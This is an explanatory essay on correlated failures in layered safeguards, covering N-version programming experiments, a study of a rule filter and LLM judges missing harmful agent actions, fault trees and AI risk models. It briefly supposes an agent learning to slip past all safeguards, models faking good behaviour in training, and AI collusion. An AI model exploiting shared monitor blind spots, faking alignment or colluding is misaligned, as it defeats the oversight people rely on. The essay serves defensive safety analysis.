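In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail on the same inputs. They had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

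Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was correct on 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once. The gap between 1,255 and 126 is about 100 standard deviations, too large to attribute to chance.

A common education does not explain the shared faults well either, because they involved programs from both universities. Some programmers made the same mistake, such as the four who compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. Other faults looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, yet the same inputs triggered them.

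About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem may be harder, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. They also suggest that ordinary testing may remove the unusual faults first and leave the common ones. If the same is true of AI safeguards, repeated testing and patching could lower every miss rate while making the remaining misses more correlated.

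The result annoyed some proponents of N-version programming, including Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped introduce the method. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the programs a classroom exercise, the specification too short and the testing inadequate, and argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own six-program study had reached a different result, finding only one identical pair among 82 faults that the developers removed before acceptance.

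On that last point, Knight and Leveson have a much stronger argument. Counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail on the same input, and Knight and Leveson could find no evidence that the UCLA study had tested independence. A separate NASA study of 20 programs did test it, using a method close to the one the critics recommended, and also rejected independence. One of the critics belonged to the group that ran the study. The complaint about students is harder to dismiss, but the critics' experiments used students too.

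Redundancy still helped in the experiment. According to the reply, the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, and a majority vote of three failed on 0.004%. The vote cut failures by a factor of about 17, but if the programs had failed independently, the failure rate would have been more than 30 times lower still. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) found clear evidence across the wider field that diversity improves reliability, but no agreement on how much and no easy way to find out for a particular system.

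In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used the original specification and generated 69 programs with 23 models in three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed the 200 tests. When those 48 were run on a million inputs, at least two failed together on 429 of them, while 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

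Voting still helped, but less than it had with the students. The average program failed on 387 inputs and the average group of three on 131. This means that when two programs failed on an input, many others usually failed too. If exactly two of the 48 had failed on each of the 429 inputs, a random group of three would almost never have contained both. Counting the inputs on which at least two programs fail can therefore understate the overlap, so it's worth also reporting how many programs fail on each one. About two-thirds of the groups of three had no failures, so the choice of programs mattered a lot.

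### A rule filter and four model judges

Yang applied these ideas to a stack that closely resembles the invented one. The stack checks the actions of AI agents with one rule layer, which looks for 174 text patterns, and four language models acting as judges. One judge was recorded as GPT-5.5, and the other three were Claude models. The test used 1,119 actions from three collections, and 560 of them were harmful enough that a safeguard should have blocked them. No attacker adapted to the safeguards during the test.

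The rule layer missed 13.4% of the 560 actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same action 1.4% of the time, and the observed rate was 1.3%. Two of the judges missed 10.5% each, so independent misses would overlap on 1.1% of actions, but they overlapped on 5.2%. The φ for these two judges is about 0.43, almost the same as for monitors B and C.

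A judge could also send an action to a human reviewer instead of allowing or blocking it. The study had no reviewers, so Yang scored everything twice, once counting "review" as a miss and once as a catch.

| Safeguards | Equivalent layers if review is a miss | Floor for the same scoring | Equivalent layers if review is a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.22–1.44 | 1.02–1.17 | 1.21–1.57 |
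| Three Claude judges | 1.46 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| Four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 | 1.79 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 1.86–2.09 | 1.01–1.09 | 1.80–2.13 |
| Rule layer and four judges | 2.77 | 1.14 | 2.25 |

Four judges therefore provided less protection than one judge combined with a set of text patterns. The figure in the last row is very uncertain because only two actions got past all five safeguards.

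Yang also measured how many harmful actions a new layer catches after three judges have missed them. With review counted as a miss, the rule layer caught 17 to 28 of these actions, depending on which three judges were in place, while a fourth judge caught 0 to 13. Even a crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of harmful actions on its own, caught 2 or 3.

Improving the rule layer had no such effect. A pack of extra rules for attacks on cloud systems cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but stopped none of the actions that any three judges had leaked. Nearly all the new catches came from one collection, and all four judges had already caught every one of those. The same would happen in the invented stack if an improved filter caught 20 of the 85 actions that only the filter misses. Its miss rate would fall from 10% to 8%, but the stack would still leak the same 5 actions. A vendor can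 therefore truthfully advertise a lower miss rate for a product that makes the customer no safer. Yang tested only one pack, so this doesn't show that better rules are generally useless.

The results depended heavily on whether a request for review counted as a catch or a miss. One judge asked for review on 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more than the others. It missed 1.4% and was easily the most accurate if those requests count as catches, but it missed 9.8% and was ordinary if they count as misses. Yang lists five conclusions that this choice reversed, and counting review as a catch favored that judge each time. "Reversed" is a little strong for some of them. For instance, the number of leaks that this judge stopped when added to the other three fell from 21 to 13 when review counted as a miss. But the 1.4% figure would badly mislead a company that has no one to read the requests.

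### How far to trust the rule-and-judge result

The rule layer and all three collections come from Yang's AgentTrust project. The developers tuned the rules on one collection and added more when the second exposed gaps, although removing those additions barely changes the measured overlap. The rules missed about 6% of harmful actions in each of these collections.

The default rules missed 53% of the 87 harmful actions in the third collection, which covers areas they were not written for, such as cloud systems. The rule layer and one judge were together worth 1.75 to 2.05 layers, but the very unequal miss rates already put the floors at 1.54 to 1.73. Two judges were worth 1.26 to 1.62. With so few harmful actions, the uncertainty ranges of the two groups all overlap.

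The result was also weaker on another team's collection of 558 risky pieces of code. Yang rescaled the layer counts so that 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence. On the main data, pairs of a rule layer and a judge scored 0.86 to 1.10, and pairs of judges scored 0.08 to 0.33. On the other team's code, the rule-judge pairs scored 0.43 to 0.49 and the judge pairs scored 0.11 to 0.19. Rules and judges still overlapped less than judges did with each other, but they were only about halfway to independence. Every safeguard missed most of these cases, so they may have been hard for both rules and models.

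Yang also tried to show that the rule layer and the judges were independent, but could not. Finding no significant correlation is not enough, because a small sample can easily hide one. Yang therefore set a limit in advance: a miss by one safeguard could change the odds of a miss by the other by at most a factor of two in either direction. None of the four pairs met it. For one pair, the data were consistent with anything from a threefold reduction in the odds to a tenfold increase. All four pairs passed a looser test, but Yang rightly discarded that test because a clearly correlated pair of judges also passed it.

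The finding about judges has stronger support. All six pairs were significantly correlated under both ways of counting, and the pattern held when Yang collected the Claude verdicts again with different model versions. The miss rates were much less stable. One Claude tier missed 95 harmful actions in the main test and 21 in the repeat, mostly because a different version of the model answered. A company could therefore still use a test's findings about which types of safeguard overlap, even though its exact miss rates would soon be out of date.

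Yang could not determine how much of the judges' overlap was due to difficulty. The study estimated how hard each action was by counting how many of the other safeguards missed it. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess shared misses, depending on which safeguards were used to measure it and how review was counted. If judges share misses because they learned from similar data, adding a judge with different training might help. If some actions are hard to recognize from the text, it probably won't, and a safeguard that uses other information would be a better choice.

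Establishing independence gets harder as safeguards improve. The invented stack's 5 leaks in 1,000 actions are enough to reject independence, which predicts 1, but the 95% range for the leak rate still runs from about 0.16% to 1.2%, making the stack equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.8 independent layers. For two safeguards that each miss 1%, independence predicts one joint miss in every 10,000 harmful actions. Ruling out a higher rate would take about 30,000 harmful actions with no joint misses, and a truly independent pair would probably fail that test because it would produce about three. Butler and Finelli likewise argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the failure rates life-critical software must meet, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently.

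### Different vendors, similar mistakes

Buying monitors from different companies is the simplest way to try to make them fail differently. Yang tested this by adding a judge from a third company, DeepSeek. Its pairings with the other four judges were each worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers when review counted as a miss, no better than two Claude models together.

Studies of language models in other tasks also find that models from different companies make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting because a surprising event makes nearly everyone wrong in the same direction. This affects human forecasters too, so it doesn't explain why the models'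 errors were so much more alike.

Models from different companies can also be very similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. They also found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors. Replacing two mediocre monitors with two excellent ones may therefore reduce the joint miss rate by less than would be expected from the monitors' individual scores.

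Correlated errors do more harm when models vote than when any one of them can block an action. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The models can't reach 98.4% in an exam, because nobody knows which one to believe on each question. A stack of safeguards can come closer to that rate of catching failures, because one correct block is enough to stop a harmful action. But false alarms also accumulate, since any safeguard can wrongly block a harmless action.

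A monitor may also share blind spots with the model it guards. Ghanem is concerned with software that one AI model writes and another checks, and proposes a simple ratio for this case:

coincident-failure ratio = checker's miss rate on the model's own flaws / checker's miss rate on flaws from elsewhere

A ratio of 1 means that the checker does equally well on flaws in a general test set and flaws produced by a closely related model. If it misses 10% of the first and 30% of the second, the ratio is 3, and the 10% in its test report understates how often it will miss the related model's flaws. Ghanem argues that requiring a separate team or vendor to do the checking no longer guarantees independence, because both groups may use the same underlying model. It is still a hypothesis that models which build, defend and attack software will fail together if they share an origin, but the ratio makes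 this easy to test for a particular pair.

### Conditions that defeat several training methods

Training is a safeguard too, but the invented table cannot show whether two training methods share weaknesses, because both shape the same model before it attempts anything. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) instead used argument to judge which of seven conditions might cause each of seven alignment techniques to fail. The conditions include sudden jumps in capability, a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour, collusion between AI systems, and tasks whose results are as hard to judge as to produce.

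Dung and Mai find nearly the same weaknesses in three techniques that fit easily into current training: feedback from people, feedback from another AI model, and the supervision of a strong model by a weaker one. They consider the last two vulnerable to the same six conditions, and human feedback vulnerable to five of those six. The exception is collusion, because no second AI system gives the feedback.

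Other pairs, such as debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Dung and Mai expect this to expose a model that is faking good behaviour. Representation engineering, which finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, might miss such a model but does not depend on a human's ability to judge difficult work. Only one listed condition clearly threatens both techniques, and it threatens six of the seven overall. In that condition, the model behaves well in training and then generalizes badly to new situations. This supports research on combining debate with representation engineering, though nobody has shown that debate works in a state-of-the-art model.

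The analysis consists of judgments that Dung and Mai call exploratory, and some are debatable. For example, their summary table treats iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. The table's yes-or-no entries also don't show how likely a failure condition is or how badly the technique would fail. Two techniques that share five unlikely failure conditions could be a better combination than two that share one likely condition.

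Still, the analysis covers a kind of correlation that φ doesn't capture, since φ describes how misses coincide across the actions in a test. The conditions in Dung and Mai's list mostly hold for a whole system or not at all, so a test on a system where they don't hold gives no sign of them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent in the invented example has learned to act in ways that get past all three safeguards every time. The expected leak rate is then 0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 1.5%, three times the rate measured in the test. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness could at best remove the 0.5%, but not the other 1%.

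## Fault trees and numbers for the Swiss-cheese model

Multiplying miss rates leaves out any weakness that defeats several safeguards at once. Safety engineers use two kinds of diagram to work out how failures combine, including shared ones. A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event. An event tree starts with something that could lead to harm, such as an attempted harmful action, and works forwards through the success or failure of each safeguard. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study's engineers broke a catastrophic reactor accident down into smaller failures, gave each one a probability and combined the probabilities.

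### The invented stack as two trees

The fault tree for the invented stack is very small:

```
A harmful action gets through
└─ AND
   ├─ A misses it (10%)
   ├─ B misses it (10%)
   └─ C misses it (10%)
```

A gate is a rule for combining the events below it. An AND gate needs all of them to happen, and an OR gate needs only one. The events at the bottom, which the engineer does not break down further, are basic events. If two basic events are independent, their probabilities combine like this:

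AND: p₁ × p₂
OR: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If three safeguards each have a 10% miss rate, the AND gate multiplies the rates and gives a 0.1% chance that all three miss, instead of the actual 0.5%. The tree's structure is correct, but the formula assumes that the misses are independent.

An event tree avoids the error if each branch has a probability that takes the earlier branches into account:

| Safeguard | Harmful actions still in play | Share it misses | Harmful actions that get past |
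|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| B | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| C | 10 | 50% | 5 |

The leak rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5%. The order B, C, A would give the same result, with shares of 10%, 50% and 10%. Filling in the last row with the 10% from monitor C's own test report, instead of 50%, would return the leak rate to 0.1%.

Most real trees also contain OR gates. Suppose the software that carries out the blocks fails on 0.1% of harmful actions, whatever the safeguards decide. A harmful action gets through if this software fails or if all three safeguards miss it, which happens 1 − 0.999 × 0.995 = 0.6% of the time. The tree has two minimal cut sets: the software failure alone, and the three misses together. A cut set with a single event deserves attention because the event has no backup. A fourth safeguard with an independent miss rate of 10% would reduce leaks due to misses from 5 in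 1,000 to 0.5, but the software would still let through 1 in 1,000.

### Adding a shared cause

To represent the overlap between monitors B and C, an engineer can add a common-cause event that makes both of them miss:

```
A harmful action gets through
└─ AND
   ├─ A misses it
   ├─ OR
   │  ├─ B misses it for a reason of its own
   │  └─ a shared cause makes B and C miss it
   └─ OR
      ├─ C misses it for a reason of its own
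      └─ a shared cause makes B and C miss it
```

The shared cause appears twice but is one event, so it either happens in both places or in neither. Let k be its probability, and let q be the probability that a monitor misses an action for a reason of its own. Each monitor has to miss 10% of actions, and both together have to miss 5%:

k + (1 − k)q = 0.10
k + (1 − k)q² = 0.05

The solution is k ≈ 4.7% and q ≈ 5.6%. The value of k is almost the same as the beta factor from the last section, 0.47, times the 10% miss rate. The tree now has two minimal cut sets:

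| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Leaks per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| A misses, and the shared cause occurs | 0.1 × 0.047 | 4.71 |
| A misses, and B and C each miss for their own reasons | 0.1 × 0.056 × 0.056 | 0.31 |
| Sum | | 5.01 |

The exact total is 5.00, which is lower than the sum because the sum counts an action twice if both cut sets occur. Engineers with thousands of cut sets often add up the probabilities anyway, since the double counting is small when failures are rare.

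As the last section showed, the same overlap can arise without a shared cause if 10% of actions are hard to recognize. Both explanations lead to 5 leaks in 1,000. Adding a third monitor of the same type would lower that only to 4.7 in 1,000 if a shared cause makes all such monitors miss, but to 3.4 if the overlap comes from difficulty, because the new monitor would have its own 30% chance of catching each hard action. The company would have to test a third monitor to find out which explanation is more accurate.

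### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical companies often use a simpler method called layer of protection analysis. They estimate how often a dangerous situation will begin, multiply by the miss rate of each protection layer, and compare the result with a frequency they have decided to tolerate:

frequency of harm = frequency of the initiating event × m₁ × m₂ × …

This method multiplies the layers' failure probabilities, as in the Swiss cheese model, and also multiplies by how often the initial trouble occurs. It has strict rules about which layers count. A layer must be able to stop the harm by itself, and it must work regardless of what started the trouble or whether the other layers have failed. The company must also be able to test it. Two shut-off systems that rely on the same sensor count as one layer. An alarm and the operator who responds to it also count as one, and the same rule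 would apply to an AI monitor and a reviewer who sees only what the monitor flags.

Suppose an agent attempts 200 harmful actions a year, and the company will tolerate one leak every two years, or 0.5 a year.

| Safeguards that count | Expected leaks per year |
|---|---|
| A, B and C, as if independent | 0.2 |
| A and one monitor | 2.0 |
| A, B and C, with the observed overlap | 1.0 |

If the company counted all three safeguards, it would wrongly approve the stack. Under the independence rule, it would count only one monitor and correctly reject the stack. The rule is cautious, but the company's estimate would be twice the true figure because it leaves out the second monitor's effect, which is to halve the number of leaks.

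A protection layer must be independent of the initiating event, which is hard to achieve in AI. In a chemical plant, a controller whose failure starts an accident can't also count as protection against it. Likewise, if an incident starts when a model attempts something harmful, the model's own tendency to refuse can't count as a layer. A monitor built on the same model might not count either, unless tests show that it catches that model's harmful actions as reliably as it catches other models'.

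### Four measures of importance

Engineers use importance measures to work out how much each part of a fault tree matters. Let P be the current leak rate, P₁ the leak rate if one safeguard misses everything, and P₀ the leak rate if that safeguard misses nothing. The common measures are:

- Birnbaum importance = P₁ − P₀
- Fussell-Vesely importance = (P − P₀) / P
- Risk reduction worth = P / P₀
- Risk achievement worth = P₁ / P

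Birnbaum importance is the difference in risk between having a useless safeguard and a perfect one. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the risk that would disappear if the safeguard were perfect, and risk reduction worth is the factor by which risk would fall in that case. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which risk would rise without the safeguard.

| Measure | Any safeguard, if independent | A, observed | B or C, observed |
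|---|---|---|---|
| Current leak rate (P) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Leak rate without the safeguard (P₁) | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Birnbaum importance | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Risk achievement worth | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk reduction worth | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

With the observed misses, each monitor's risk achievement worth is only 2, because if one monitor is removed, the other still catches most of what it would have caught. The filter's worth is 10 in both cases, but removing it adds 9 leaks per 1,000 actions if the safeguards are independent and 45 in the invented table. A company should therefore report the leak rate next to the ratio.

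An analyst can easily get P₁ wrong by calculating it from only the actions a safeguard missed. Monitor B missed 100 actions, and 5 of those leaked, a rate of 5%. Dividing that rate by the overall leak rate of 0.5% gives B a worth of 10, which is five times too high. The estimate is too high because the actions B misses are unusually likely to get past C as well. If the company switched B off, C would also have to deal with the actions B used to catch, and only 1% of all actions would get past both A and C.

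Fussell-Vesely importance can't rank the three safeguards because the only minimal cut set contains all three misses. Making any one safeguard perfect would remove every leak, so P₀ is zero and the importance is 1 for all of them. Risk reduction worth is infinite for all three for the same reason. Neither measure helps a company decide which safeguard to improve or which it could do without.

Fussell-Vesely importance is more useful when a tree has several cut sets. In the tree with a shared cause, removing that cause would leave 0.31 leaks per 1,000 actions, so its importance is (5 − 0.31) / 5 = 0.94. Removing the misses due only to monitor B would leave 4.71, so their importance is 0.06. If the shared cause is real, the company should work on what the monitors have in common before it fixes B's other faults.

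### Reason's picture and its critics

Reason believed that safety could be measured, but he did not try to calculate the chance that the holes would line up. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) describes how he compared an organization to a patient whose doctor checks a few signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure. He then helped develop Tripod, a method funded by the oil company Shell, which used indicators for different types of underlying failure. Such indicators can show that an organization is in poor condition, but they don't give the probability of an accident.

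Shappell and Wiegmann objected that the Swiss-cheese picture gives users no way to identify the slices and holes in a real system, and they produced a classification of human errors for investigators. Luxhøj and Maurino, who worked on a risk model for aviation, complained that the picture doesn't explain how organizational, local and individual factors are connected. Estimating a leak rate requires both kinds of information.

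Even regular users of the Swiss-cheese model disagree about what its picture means. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a survey by Perneger of health professionals who used the model and felt comfortable with it. Only half correctly read the arrow as a path towards an accident, and only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes. Most thought that fixing a hole would make the system safer, but few said the same of adding a barrier.

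The Swiss-cheese model began in a pub in 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added the holes. Reason made only modest claims for it. He later acknowledged that no experiment could refute it, and said that it was "never intended to be a scientific model on that level." He cared more about whether it was useful in practice. By contrast, a test can easily refute the claim that three particular safeguards let through 0.1% of harmful actions, and Reason's model is not evidence for that number.

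The strongest critics of the Swiss cheese model prefer systems theory, which treats accidents as the result of interactions across a whole system. Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment on separately written programs with Knight, considers the model a new version of the 1930s domino model, in which each event triggers the next. She also objects that the Swiss cheese model assumes independent barriers. Sidney Dekker worries that people who see a system as separate parts will try to perfect each part and neglect the whole. Erik Hollnagel classifies the model as "complex linear" and contrasts it with models in which causes and effects influence each other.

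Their objection matters for AI safeguards because harm can occur when every component works as designed. Suppose a monitor pauses any session that looks suspicious, and a separate program restarts any session that has stalled. The monitor catches a harmful action and pauses the session, but the other program restarts it and the action goes through. A fault tree that contains only misses has no event for this failure, since no safeguard missed anything. An engineer could add the restart to the tree, but only after realizing it might happen.

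Leveson's alternative, system-theoretic process analysis, looks at the commands that parts of a system give each other. Analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give a command, to fail to give it, to give it at the wrong time or to end it too soon. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes it, along with fault and event trees, among the methods that AI developers could adapt. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) discusses systems thinking for cases where people lose control of an AI system. The analysis could well uncover the conflict between the monitor and the restart program. It would not estimate how many harmful actions get through because of that conflict, so the company would still have to run tests.

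Larouzee and Le Coze defend Reason, arguing that his model does consider the whole system because it includes senior managers' decisions. They say Leveson misreads it by treating a worker's unsafe act as the final event, when the final event is the accident. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, also argues that the critics got the model wrong. Larouzee and Le Coze suggest that some criticism has commercial motives, since safety researchers sell competing methods, but those motives don't affect whether the barriers are independent.

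Leveson's criticism about independence applies better to multiplying miss rates than to Reason's own account, in which latent conditions can act as shared causes. For example, managers who cut spending on training or maintenance may weaken several barriers at once. One of Reason's diagrams from 1993 has a separate arrow for the direct effect of management decisions on the barriers. People who multiply miss rates leave out this part of his theory.

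### A published model of AI risk

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, have published an unusually detailed quantitative model. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, studied nine types of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each type, they estimated how much more damage attackers would do with the help of AI:

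expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An AND gate gives an attack's chance of success because the attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, just as a leak occurs only if every safeguard fails.

For attacks without AI, the researchers based the probabilities on historical data from government agencies, security companies and the media, and an expert reviewed each model. To estimate the effect of AI, they used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), Cybench and BountyBench. Because a benchmark score doesn't directly show how likely a real attack is to succeed, they asked experts what each value would be if a given task were the hardest that the attackers' AI could solve.

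For ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability, or 50 estimates in total. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. For the other eight types of attack, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different cybersecurity experts.

| Part of the model | Result |
|---|---|
| AI capability treated as current in October 2025 | 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks solved |
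| Types of attack for which this AI raised the estimated risk | 7 of 9 |
| Gap between Claude's and the experts' probabilities | Within 6% on average, never above 15% |
| Gap for quantities, such as the number of attackers | Claude's estimates up to 70% lower |
| Gap for the total increase in risk | Experts' estimates higher, in some cases more than ten times as high |

The model multiplies its factors, so moderate disagreements about each one can produce a very large difference in the result. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% too low, the product would be about 97% too low. The risk estimates for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies fell when attackers had AI. Claude's explanation was that current tools could hinder skilled attackers, but its estimates also had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which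 lowered the averages, so at least part of the fall is probably an error. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the AI capabilities they treated as current are now well out of date.

Their model assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, either because they got past the safeguards or because they modified an AI that anyone can download. It therefore does not measure how well an AI company's safeguards work. A company could multiply the model's damage estimate by the leak rate of its own safeguards, but any error in that rate would carry over to the result. If the true rate were 0.5%, using 0.1% would make the estimated damage five times too low.

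The researchers also used Shapley values to divide the increase in risk among the four factors. They used a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply, and the same scale suits the invented stack. If cutting leaks by a factor of ten counts as one layer, the filter's Shapley value is 1.00 layers and each monitor's is 0.65. These add up to the whole stack's 2.30 equivalent layers. The difference between the filter and the monitors is much clearer here than in the earlier scores of 345 and 325 stopped actions. Those scores depend mostly on easy catches, whereas on the logarithmic scale a cut from 10 leaks to 1 counts as much as a cut from 1,000 to 100.

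### How AI risk models treat dependence

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) represents its scenarios as Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that directly influence it. If an attacker's skill affects several steps, the modeller can add skill as a common cause of all of them. When no common cause is known, the modeller can link the steps with statistical tools called copulas, but the paper leaves these out to keep the model simple. It also treats alternative routes to the same goal as independent and sets the probability of unlisted causes to zero.

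In the cyberattack model, the experts estimated each step's chance of success given only that the previous step had succeeded. This works if a step can succeed only after all the earlier ones have, but it can fail when several safeguards check the same action. For the invented stack, the method gives the correct 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5% in the order A, B, C, but 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% in the order B, A, C. The second result is too low because it uses monitor C's 10% miss rate on all actions that filter A misses, instead of its 50% miss rate on actions that both A and B miss.

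The researchers do account for one kind of dependence between estimates. They run the calculation many times with different plausible values, taking all the values in each run from the same expert. Suppose one expert believes that three independent safeguards each miss 5% of actions, and another believes they each miss 15%. Using one expert at a time gives an average leak rate of 0.175%. Mixing their estimates at random would give 0.1%, because the three high estimates would appear together less often. Using one expert per run allows for experts who are too optimistic about every safeguard, but it doesn't capture safeguards that miss the same actions.

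Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume their parameters are independent, although this is rarely justified. They explain that the assumption is tempting because the number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten.

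For safeguards, even knowing how many misses every pair shares isn't enough to determine the number of leaks. The pairs in the invented stack share 10, 10 and 50 misses, so there could be anywhere from 0 to 10 leaks. Describing every possible overlap takes 7 numbers for three safeguards and 1,023 for ten. Few companies have enough data to estimate that many, so anyone modelling a large stack has to make some assumption about dependence. They should at least state the assumption and show how the leak rate changes under a different one.

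Jackson and some of the same colleagues have proposed another Bayesian network to estimate whether a cyber threat exceeds a risk limit. It includes defensive measures as separate events, so it could in principle show how much each one reduces the risk. But its probability tables can grow exponentially as the network becomes more complex, and a standard Bayesian network can't contain feedback loops, such as an attacker and a defender who keep responding to each other.

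### Problems still open in September 2026

The September 2026 report by Jackson and colleagues draws on a workshop with 22 experts and lists many unsolved problems. Researchers don't agree on whether fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks or something else best suits each type of AI risk. Most existing models describe one likely course of events against a fixed defence, although attackers and defenders change their behaviour. Modellers can update a model often or include these reactions directly, but the second option requires many more uncertain estimates.

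A model also covers only the scenarios its makers chose, so its total may be a lower bound on the risk. That may be good enough for comparing two safeguards against the same threat, but not for showing that the total risk is below a limit, as a safety case usually must. Coverage is especially poor for loss of control, where the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds a lack of detailed threat modelling and uncertainty estimates.

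Validating a risk model may be the hardest problem. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the worst AI disasters have not happened. Nuclear regulators have used near misses to check their risk models, but records of AI near misses are poor. The workshop participants suggested testing parts of a model instead, for example by measuring in an experiment how much AI helps novices with one step of an attack. Researchers can also vary each input to see whether the conclusions still hold.

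Murray and colleagues tried a different check. They secretly replaced three of 12 probabilities, and the reasons given for them, with false ones, then asked a cybersecurity expert to review all 12. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it tested only one reviewer, and a reviewer who can spot planted errors may still accept an estimate that is wrong for a less obvious reason. Using AI models as the experts is also a problem because systems like those under assessment would then be estimating their own risks.

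Many workshop participants wanted several models of each risk instead of one. Two models might give different estimates of the damage but show the same safeguard reducing it most, and that could be enough for a spending decision. Matching results are good evidence only if the models rest on different assumptions. If ten models all treated the invented safeguards as independent, they would all wrongly show the filter and the monitors to be equally important.

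## What near misses reveal, from nuclear power and aviation

Serious accidents are rare in nuclear power and aviation, so both industries also study events that could have become accidents. In a near miss, some safeguards fail but no serious harm follows. A hazard is a condition that could cause harm, even if nothing has happened yet, such as a gap in a filter's rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls an event or condition a precursor if it could have led to severe reactor core damage had more things failed. "Incident" has no settled meaning. The main US aviation reporting system uses it for events that fall short of an accident. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, would count as an incident any event that weakens a developer's case that its AI system poses no threat to national security.

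The definition can change which safeguard looks weakest. In the invented stack, a company could count every harmful action that at least one safeguard missed and another caught, or only those that two safeguards missed:

| Definition of a near miss | Near misses | Missed by A | Missed by B | Missed by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one safeguard misses, but no leak | 230 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Two safeguards miss, and the third catches | 55 | 10 | 50 | 50 |

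The three safeguards look equally weak under the broad definition. Under the narrow one, which covers 55 cases, each monitor failed five times as often as the filter. A safeguard's marginal contribution is the number of these cases in which it was the last one left, which is 45 for the filter and 5 for each monitor.

If the filter runs first, then monitor B, then monitor C, and checking stops at the first catch, only 5 of the 55 are recorded as double misses. Nobody learns that both monitors would have missed 45 of the actions the filter stopped.

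### How the NRC scores a near miss

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme began in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), its main purpose was to estimate the risk from all operating plants together. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how it works now:

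1. Plant operators report certain events to the NRC. Idaho National Laboratory screens the reports and sets aside about 85% of them.
2. An analyst reviews each remaining event, often with a simple worst-case calculation, and drops those that clearly pose little risk.
3. For the others, the analyst maps the event onto a risk model of that plant, which consists of event trees and fault trees. If the model leaves out something important, the analyst adds it.
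4. The analyst marks everything that failed or was out of service as failed. Equipment that worked, or that nobody needed, keeps a chance of failing.
5. The model calculates the probability of core damage.

If the reactor shut down unexpectedly, the result is the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given that event. If equipment was broken for a while but nothing else happened, the result is the increase in the chance of core damage over that period.

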